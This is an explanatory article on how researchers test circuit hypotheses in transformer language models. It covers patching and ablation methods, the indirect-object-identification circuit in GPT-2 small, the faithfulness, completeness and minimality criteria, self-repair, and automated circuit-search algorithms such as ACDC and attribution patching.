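# What evidence validates a circuit hypothesis in mechanistic interpretability?

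## What does a circuit hypothesis claim, and how was it first tested?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the internal computations of neural networks and try to describe them as procedures a person can follow. A network learns these procedures in training, so researchers have to reconstruct them afterwards. Many reconstructions take the form of a circuit hypothesis, the claim that a small set of the network's parts, connected in a stated way, produces a particular behaviour. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) regret that researchers have often presented such hypotheses as conclusions. They note that the final check on a circuit usually uses three criteria from a 2022 study of how a small language model picks the right name to end a sentence.

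### Parts, edges and interventions

Most circuit research on language models concerns transformers, the type of network behind the current ones. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers for each token position. Every layer changes that list twice. Its attention heads copy information from some positions to others, and its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to what is already there. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, slightly simplified:

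h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the list after layer l, a(l) is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and f(l) is the output of its MLP layer. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts h at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

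Because all parts add to the same stream, a later part can read what any earlier part wrote there. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the routes between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an image classifier and used features as nodes, meaning neurons or combinations of neurons that respond to something recognisable. Researchers on language models have mostly used whole heads and MLP layers, which are coarser units.

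Researchers can learn what a part contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs on one input) with values that carry no information about that input. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the part's average activation over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its activation on another prompt.

Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing the activation of one part of the model with the saved one. If the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Repeating this for every part shows only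 which parts matter to the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts ask for a city, so patching will not reveal a part that makes the model answer with a city.

The direction of the patch matters too. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt does not. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run shows which parts are necessary for the behaviour, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows which parts are enough to restore it. The results can differ completely. Suppose the behaviour depends on part C, which becomes active only if parts A and B both do. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, but restoring just one of them does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough to activate C, restoring one of them brings the behaviour back, and corrupting only one has no visible effect.

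### Three claims in one sentence

The statement "these heads are the circuit for this task" can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence. It can mean that the heads are sufficient, so the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. It can mean that the intact model uses these heads, and nothing else important, to perform the task. Or it can mean that each head does what the researchers say it does, for instance that one detects a repeated name and another copies a name to the output.

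The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case, constructed by Makelov and colleagues, in which a patch changes the model's answer through a route that the model did not use before the intervention. The patch acts on a mixture of two components. One varies with the concept under study but has no connection to the output, and the other affects the output but is normally dormant. Patching the mixture passes a signal from the first to the second, which changes the answer. Redundancy produces the opposite mistake. If two parts can each do the same job, ablating one changes little, so a part that the model does use looks dispensable.

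*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that if ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour, this supports a claim only about that ablation on those prompts. It does not yet show that only those parts produce the behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

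The first circuit studies, published in the online journal Distill, focused mainly on the claim about roles. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence to argue that certain neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 detect curves. Images optimised to excite the neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that excited them most. The neurons responded as expected to artificial curves, and when the researchers rotated an image, one neuron stopped responding as the neuron for the next orientation became active. For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and his labels separated cleanly by how strongly the neuron had responded. The remaining arguments came from the connections. The researchers could read a curve-detecting procedure off the weights, and later neurons that took input from the detectors responded to circles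 and spirals. A replacement with hand-set weights, which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues built in *Curve Circuits* (2021), also behaved much like the original neurons. The case is strong because an error in one of these methods would be unlikely to recur in all the others. Olah and colleagues still allowed that the neurons might have some rare second function, and acknowledged that they did not understand many of the smaller weights.

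### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a behaviour that involves attention heads from the first layer to the last of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

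A model can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out this procedure.

| Class | Heads | Role in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | At the second "John", register that the name has occurred before, and where |
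| Induction Heads | 4 | Do the same by another method, using the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and turn the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they read |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Mover Heads are out of action |

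They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a new technique, path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of the patched head, so it doesn't show whether the head affects the output directly or through other heads. Path patching separates these two effects. It needs an original prompt and a new one. Here the new prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no right answer. It also needs a sender, which is one attention head, and a receiver, which is either the final state of the residual stream or one kind of input (queries, keys or values) to a group of later heads. Queries and keys together determine where a head attends, and values determine what it copies. The procedure runs as follows.

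1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its activation from the new prompt and freeze every other attention head at its original activation. Let the model recompute the MLP layers and the layer normalisation (a rescaling step).
3. Record the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver, which gets the recorded value. Everything after the receiver recomputes normally. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model.

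The freezing in step 2 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through a third attention head. The sender can then affect the receiver only directly or through MLP layers. A fall in the logit difference therefore shows that the answer depends on something the receiver gets from the sender without another head in between. Path patching does not identify what the receiver gets.

Wang and colleagues first used the final residual stream as the receiver. Patching each of three heads caused a large fall, and they named these the Name Mover Heads. Two others caused a large rise and were named the Negative Name Mover Heads. They then used the queries of the Name Mover Heads as the receiver, found the four S-Inhibition Heads, and repeated the step until they reached the Previous Token Heads.

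The researchers needed other experiments to test the heads' roles, and the quality of those experiments varies. To check that Name Mover Heads copy names, they computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The test of the S-Inhibition Heads was more demanding. These heads might carry information about which name is repeated or where it first appeared, so the researchers patched in activations from sentences where the two cues conflicted. The resulting logit difference was approximately 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each cue counts as 1 if intact and −1 if inverted, and the name cue counts as 0 if random. The formula's average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. With both cues inverted, the logit difference favored "John"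 about as strongly as it had favored "Mary" before patching. This is good evidence for the claimed role because the account predicts graded changes in both directions, not just some loss of performance.

Wang and colleagues studied the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads less closely. They did not have time for the checks they wanted to run on those heads' weights, and they did not investigate how the Induction Heads produce a position cue.

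### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The researchers tested the circuit as a whole by mean-ablating every attention head outside it. They took the averages from the sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over the IOI sentences, which all repeat a name, would have preserved a clue. They left the MLP layers in place throughout. Any claim that the 26 heads suffice needs that qualification, because the logit difference dropped to −1.1 when the researchers ablated all MLP layers after the first.

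Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. The first criterion, faithfulness, requires the gap |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. This result was measured with one ablation method, and Sharkey and colleagues cite later work by Miller and colleagues in which such scores change with the method.

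Faithfulness alone was not enough to validate the circuit, as the researchers had already discovered by accident. To check whether they had overlooked any Name Mover Heads, they ablated all three known ones at once. If their account was correct and complete, the model should have lost the behaviour, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers classed the eight with the largest effect as Backup Name Mover Heads. Only four of the eight closely resemble the original heads in normal operation. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

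Their toy example shows why a faithfulness test can miss such redundancy. A model contains two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the whole task. For illustration, suppose the logit difference is 3 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. A researcher who has found only C₁ ablates everything else and still gets 3, a perfect result, even though C₂, half of the mechanism, is missing from the hypothesis.

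Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same parts are ablated in both. Formally, for every subset K of the circuit, the gap |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| must stay small, where "\ K" means ablating the parts in K as well.

| Proposed circuit | Parts removed from both (K) | Circuit scores | Model scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | none | 3 | 3 | 0 |
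| C₁ | all of C₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C₁ and C₂ | all of C₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C₁ and C₂ | everything in both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Niels and Iván, two participants in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, point out in a post on the forum LessWrong that the rows where K is empty are the same as the faithfulness test. An unfaithful circuit therefore always counts as incomplete too, even when the problem is that it includes a part it doesn't need.

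Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary parts. For each part v, there must be some set K of other circuit parts such that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large. K is removed first because it may contain backups that hide the effect of removing v. In the toy model, removing one part of C₁ from the combined circuit changes nothing while C₂ still works, but if C₂ is removed first, removing that same part lowers the score from 3 to 0.

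The criterion examines parts one at a time, so it can pass parts that are unnecessary as a group. Niels and Iván imagine a circuit with one useful part and two others that always output +1 and −1. Removing either of the two ruins the answer, so both pass, even though removing them together does no harm because their outputs cancel.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, some of them barely. With the other three S-Inhibition Heads removed, ablating head 9 in layer 7 reduced the logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24. For two of the backup heads, the researchers had to remove all the Name Mover and Negative Name Mover Heads before ablation had any effect, and even then the logit difference fell only from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop equal to about 1% of the model's normal score. Since the criterion requires only one favourable K per head, this is weak evidence that the model ordinarily relies on those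 two.

Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have some 67 million subsets. The researchers tried random subsets and then whole classes of heads, and found small gaps between circuit and model. They also ran a greedy search, which built K by adding the head with the largest effect at each step. It found sets for which circuit and model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The sets they list contain four to seven heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what the failures had in common.

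Wang and colleagues also compared their full circuit of 26 heads with a naive version of 13 heads, which had no backup or negative heads and fewer Induction and Duplicate Token Heads. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so it would have seemed better if judged by faithfulness alone. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads did show that the naive circuit was incomplete, which supports the full circuit. Under the greedy search, however, both circuits failed by similar margins. Wang and colleagues state in their introduction that their circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests".

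Wang and colleagues also tested the account without ablating anything. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the part that introduces John and Mary and the part in which John gives something away, so that both names occurred twice. The model scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John instead brought the error rate to 0.4%, so added length was not the cause. The result supports the part of the account that concerns repetition, but it is much weaker evidence for the 26 heads. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary" on these prompts, which their analysis does not cover.

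## Does a high faithfulness score show that the circuit is right?

The IOI circuit's score of 87% came from one version of an experiment that researchers can set up in many ways. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that go into such a score. It compares seven published studies, and no two made all six choices the same way.

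| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or learned features | Heads |
| Kind of component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, an activation from another prompt, or noise | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those the circuit does not name | Only those it does not name |
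| Direction | Ablate during a clean run, or restore clean activations in a corrupted run | Ablate |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

### What moves the 87%

Miller and colleagues repeated the IOI test with different choices of method, and some versions gave scores above 100% while others gave scores below 0%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favors the right name over the wrong one more strongly than the full model does, and a score below 0% means that the circuit assigns the wrong name a higher probability.

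Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, regardless of which positions the circuit specifies, also lowered the score.

The score also depends on two details of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues computed their means from around seven prompts per sentence template, and the score rises steadily as that number grows. They also averaged the logit differences over all prompts before turning them into a percentage. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Taking percentages first also gives substantially higher scores on the real data.

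An average also hides how much the score varies across prompts. With the method held fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50%, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can arise when the full model barely prefers either name, because calculating the percentage then means dividing by a number close to zero. Prompts that open with the repeated name scored systematically higher than those that open with the other name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and ask researchers to report the worst case too.

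In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso searched for the inputs on which circuits fail worst. They found inputs on which published circuits diverge from the full model, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues, in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), note in their review of earlier work. A circuit with this problem may still describe part of the mechanism, but we can learn little from its average score about the prompts on which it fails.

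### Does the ablation define the task?

To find out why the choices matter, Miller and colleagues studied X-Proportion, a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because a compiler had built it from a written program, with no training. At each position in a string, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The head uses only the position of each token from this edge.

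Whether that edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Resample ablation substitutes an activation from another string, but position 3 carries the same positional information in every string, so the output doesn't change and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys that information, which changes the output and makes the edge look essential. Earlier researchers had included the edge in the reference circuit, then gave lower scores to search algorithms that missed it because they used resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation and made all the algorithms work on edges, every algorithm they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

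Miller et al. conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". In indirect object identification, zero ablation tests whether the circuit can do the whole task, including working out that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation preserves the information that all the prompts share, including that a name comes next, so it tests only whether the circuit can pick the right name.

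This explains some of the disagreement. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other without contradiction. Both versions of the X-Proportion circuit correctly describe the same program, and they differ only in whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

The explanation doesn't cover the other discrepancies, because averaging over more prompts or computing percentages in a different order doesn't change the task. Miller and colleagues also think some choices have a right answer. They say researchers should test a circuit stated as edges by ablating edges, and a circuit stated for particular token positions at those positions. The IOI hypothesis specifies both. Under the test that fits it best, its median score was well over 100%, which suggests that the connections left out of the circuit normally weaken the preference for the right name. Stating the task makes a score interpretable,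 but the score is still based only on outputs, so it may not reveal a redundant second circuit.

### Which value should replace an activation?

Zero ablation is the simplest option and works for any task, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a head's output is never close to zero in normal use, zeroing it gives later parts of the network an input unlike anything they received in training.

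Means and activations from other prompts stay closer to normal operation and remove only the information that varies between prompts. However, a mean depends on which prompts are averaged, and resample ablation uses a value the model produced on another prompt, which carries information about that prompt. Miller and colleagues saw this effect in a circuit for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave 33% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Resample ablation reduced accuracy to 0%, because the replacement always came from an athlete in a different sport and so pointed to a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. This does not refute its discoverers, who wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

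Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage that are both present in the sports example. Deletion is the loss of the information the part carried about the current prompt, and only this loss measures what the part contributed. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or can conflict with the model's other signals.

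Their remedy is to replace the part's activation with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(Mₐ(x), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on prompt x, Mₐ(x) is its output with the part fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over the task's prompts. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. The expected damage from a random replacement, as in resample ablation, is an average of the damage done by many constants, none of which does less than the best one. Any extra damage from another prompt-independent method must therefore be spoofing. Li and Janson search for the best constant by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent.

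"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" ablated attention heads and MLP layers one at a time on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. The paper attributes most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods to spoofing, in which the replacement value misleads later parts of the model.

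The main alternative to the optimal constant is a replacement taken from a carefully chosen prompt. If that prompt matches the original except for the names, the replacement will rarely conflict with the rest of the computation. Li and Janson accept that this works well where researchers can construct such pairs, and their own rankings of parts agree closely with the rankings it produces (a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.59 for zero ablation). Many behaviours have no obvious matched prompt, which favours the optimal constant.

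Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without a part, which is a reasonable way to judge the part's importance. But the constant it substitutes is fitted to the task's prompts, so it can preserve whatever those prompts have in common, just as a mean can. A circuit that scores well under optimal ablation may therefore still depend on parts outside it to establish what kind of answer the prompt needs.

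The choice still determines results in current research. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models of three to four billion parameters learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt when the labels are arbitrary words. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of 2 nats makes the right label about seven times as likely as the wrong one. To test their circuit in Qwen3-4B, they kept 67 named attention heads and the late MLP layers and replaced the output of every other head at the end of the prompt, where the model answers. Earlier positions ran normally, so the test covers only the last stage of the computation.

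Using averages over ordinary text as replacements reduced the margin on rare-word labels from 1.13 nats to −0.79. A random set of heads of the same size gave −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.82. The drop therefore doesn't show that the circuit failed, because the replacements had pushed the model so far from its normal state that the test could not distinguish a good set of heads from a bad one. Gao and Gao then took replacements from prompts with the same pair of labels and enlarged the circuit to 79 heads. The enlarged circuit kept about 60% of the margin, while a random set kept about 14%.

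That comparison was also flawed at first, because the researchers took each replacement activation from the next prompt in their file, which often contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels. These activations improved the circuit's performance on one set of prompts. Correcting the mistake moved the circuit's result on that set from 0.49 nats above the intact model's to 0.28 nats below it.

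Gao and Gao's final circuit has 189 heads. Under resample ablation, its margin on rare-word labels is 1.26 nats larger than the intact model's. They call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because the late heads outside it mostly work against the answer. Under the faithfulness criterion from the IOI study, however, a gap in either direction counts against a circuit, and this gap is larger than the intact model's entire margin.

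### Self-repair

It is hard to judge a part's importance by ablating it if the rest of the model responds to the loss. Wang and colleagues had encountered this problem with the Backup Name Mover Heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for it in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts.

Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit with every other part held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the researcher ablates the layer and lets everything after it recompute. For most layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect, although the drop should have been at least as large because ablation also removes information that later layers would use.

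When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, which they named the hydra effect. Late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected might cause it.

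Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study to single attention heads, several model families and general text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that an average describes it poorly. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

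Part of this self-repair comes from LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number. This enlarges every other part's contribution, even though no other part has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% to LayerNorm, but they describe this sometimes as a share of self-repair and sometimes as a share of the head's direct effect, and they treat it as a rough indication. For one head they examined closely, on the tokens where it mattered most, LayerNorm enlarged the other contributions in 91% of cases under resample ablation and in all cases under zero ablation.

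Another part comes from cancellation. Suppose one head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this kind of opposition in five of seven model families, where each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer has just written, on almost every token and without any ablation. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so experience with the IOI circuit may understate the problem in newer models.

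Because of self-repair, a part can be important even if ablating it has little effect, and the size of the effect may not match the size of the part's contribution. A part that compensates for an ablation may also have a different role in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda note that the Backup Name Mover Heads also copy names on more general text, which suggests that they are ordinary name-copying heads rather than dedicated backups.

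Self-repair does limited damage to circuit research. A researcher who only wants to know whether a head belongs in the circuit does not need its exact effect, and Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest. Partial repair will not hide those parts, but it can lead researchers to misclassify borderline ones. Repair can also be complete on narrow sets of prompts, and it nearly was for the Name Mover Heads in the IOI task.

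### Choosing between circuits of the same size

A test of the whole circuit also ablates any backups outside it, so they can't compensate. But the remaining parts still receive altered inputs and respond to them. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion, and they asked whether it can give the worse of two circuits a higher faithfulness score.

They compared only circuits of equal size, since a larger one might do better just by keeping more of the model. Each circuit received two scores. The faithfulness score F, from 100 prompts, measures how closely the circuit's whole probability distribution over answers matches the model's, using a standard measure called KL divergence. The behaviour score Q, from 100 other prompts, is in most tasks the percentage of answers on which circuit and model agree. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower, faithfulness misranks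 the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

The researchers first made candidate circuits by swapping some parts of known circuits for others. Under resample ablation, faithfulness misranked some pairs of candidates in all fourteen tasks. The rates were 4.4–7.8% in four tasks with published circuits and 0.7–16.3% in ten small models with built-in circuits. The researchers then ran four automatic circuit-search algorithms and compared the outputs of each algorithm with one another. The results on the four tasks with published circuits were as follows.

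| Algorithm | Misranked, resample | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero | Average loss in Q when misranked, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Zero ablation misranked more pairs than resample ablation for every algorithm. But when Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of itself, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation only 3.9%. Switching to logit difference or probability difference did not solve the problem, since both had error rates similar to the original measure's under resample ablation.

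The last column of the table shows how much worse the wrongly preferred circuit was. Under resample ablation, the gap was typically only one or two points, which is small on 100 test prompts, so some of these reversals may be noise. The gap can be much larger under zero ablation. Among edited circuits for the task of comparing two years, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the wrongly preferred circuit was on average 26 points worse.

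To test whether altered inputs were to blame, the researchers selected 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a gap of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the ablated signals to their values in the intact model. For each pair they tried up to 50 random selections of signals, counting a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resample ablation. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough.

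This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the wrong rankings. It is weaker evidence that they are the main cause, because one success in up to 50 attempts was enough and the restored signals may give a circuit information it could not compute itself. Geng and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation and offer the procedure as a diagnosis rather than a better score.

Q has a limitation too, because Geng and colleagues also measure it under resample ablation. They call a circuit better if it agrees with the model more often while receiving signals from other prompts. This may explain some of the higher error rates under mean and zero ablation, where F and Q use different replacements. Even when the replacements match, the two scores can legitimately disagree, because a tiny shift in probabilities can change the top answer and a large shift can leave it unchanged. Geng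 and colleagues claim only that faithfulness fails to track behaviour, since a circuit with a perfect Q could still reach the model's answers by a different mechanism.

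## Can a circuit found by an algorithm be trusted if other circuits also pass?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, choosing at each step which heads to patch next. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges between its heads and MLP layers, so researchers have written algorithms to automate the search. Each run returns a single circuit and doesn't show how many others would have scored as well.

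### How ACDC searches

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced the algorithm ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher supplies prompts that produce the behaviour, corrupted versions that do not, and a threshold τ.

1. Start with the full model as the candidate circuit, and visit its nodes in order from the output back to the input.
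2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace the activation it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges deleted earlier stay corrupted.
3. Compare the output probabilities with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly.
4. If corrupting this edge raised the KL divergence by less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
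5. Repeat for every other edge into the node, then move to the next node. The edges that remain form the circuit.

Whether ACDC deletes an edge depends on which edges it has already deleted, so when edges are redundant, the result depends on the order in which it tests them. Suppose edges A and B carry the same information, and the KL divergence is 0 if either remains but 1 if both are deleted. With a threshold of τ = 0.1, ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first and keeps the other. Two runs that test them in different orders therefore return different circuits, both with a KL divergence of 0. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change their results in one experiment.

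*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* evaluates ACDC mainly by whether it recovers circuits that people had already found. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and these covered all five types of component in the known circuit. It did less well on indirect object identification (IOI), where it missed the Negative Name Mover Heads when it used logit difference as its measure. Those heads lower the logit difference, so a search that tries to keep it high can remove them.

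Agreement with a human-found circuit is weak evidence, because that circuit may itself be wrong. The IOI reference circuit has 1,041 edges, and Conmy and colleagues expect such reference circuits to include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. The people who found these circuits also relied on patching, so an algorithm based on patching may repeat their mistakes.

Overlap also counts all edges equally. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) studied edge attribution patching (EAP), a faster algorithm whose circuits share most of their nodes with human-found ones. On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP's circuits completely failed to reproduce the model's behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. One reason was that EAP had scored a single essential edge, from the input to the first MLP layer, too low.

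### Estimating patches instead of running them

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge, which becomes impractical for large models or small units. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every one of them from two forward passes and one backward pass:

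estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output score changes with the activation, measured on the clean prompt. EAP applies this formula to edges and keeps those with the largest absolute estimates.

The formula assumes that the score changes at a constant rate between the clean activation and the corrupted one. The function f(a) = min(a, 1), for example, rises with a until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. If patching moves a from 2 to 0, the true change is 0 − 1 = −1. But the gradient at a = 2 is 0, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, which makes an important part look irrelevant.

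Averaging the gradient between the clean and corrupted inputs fixes this. The gradient is 0 between 2 and 1, and 1 between 1 and 0, so its average is ½ and the estimate becomes −2 × ½ = −1. Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG approximates this average using five blends of the two inputs. In the example, gradients at 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 would give −0.8. On GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. But on IOI with logit difference, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on real patching recovered more than 80%.

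Kramár and colleagues found the same flatness in attention. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to its queries or keys have almost no effect, but a large change can redirect it. Their method, AtP*, recomputes the attention exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. It also addresses cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If a part raises the score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later parts, its true total effect is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To disrupt such cancellation, AtP* repeats the estimate with the gradient through one layer blocked at a time and averages the absolute values of the results.

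According to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, so repairs at the patched part are not enough. They estimate how fast the gradient is changing and add a correction, which takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score, and a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. A single correction would still fail on min(a, 1), because at a = 2 the gradient is zero and is not changing. Their multi-step version, which recomputes the correction along the way, would detect the slope below a = 1.

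These estimates help decide what to patch, but they don't replace patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared EAP's estimates with real patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects. EAP still matched human-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, which is another reason not to rely heavily on such matches. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first, then ACDC on what remains. Kramár and colleagues likewise rank parts by the estimates, then check the highest-ranked ones by real patching.

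### Models with a known circuit

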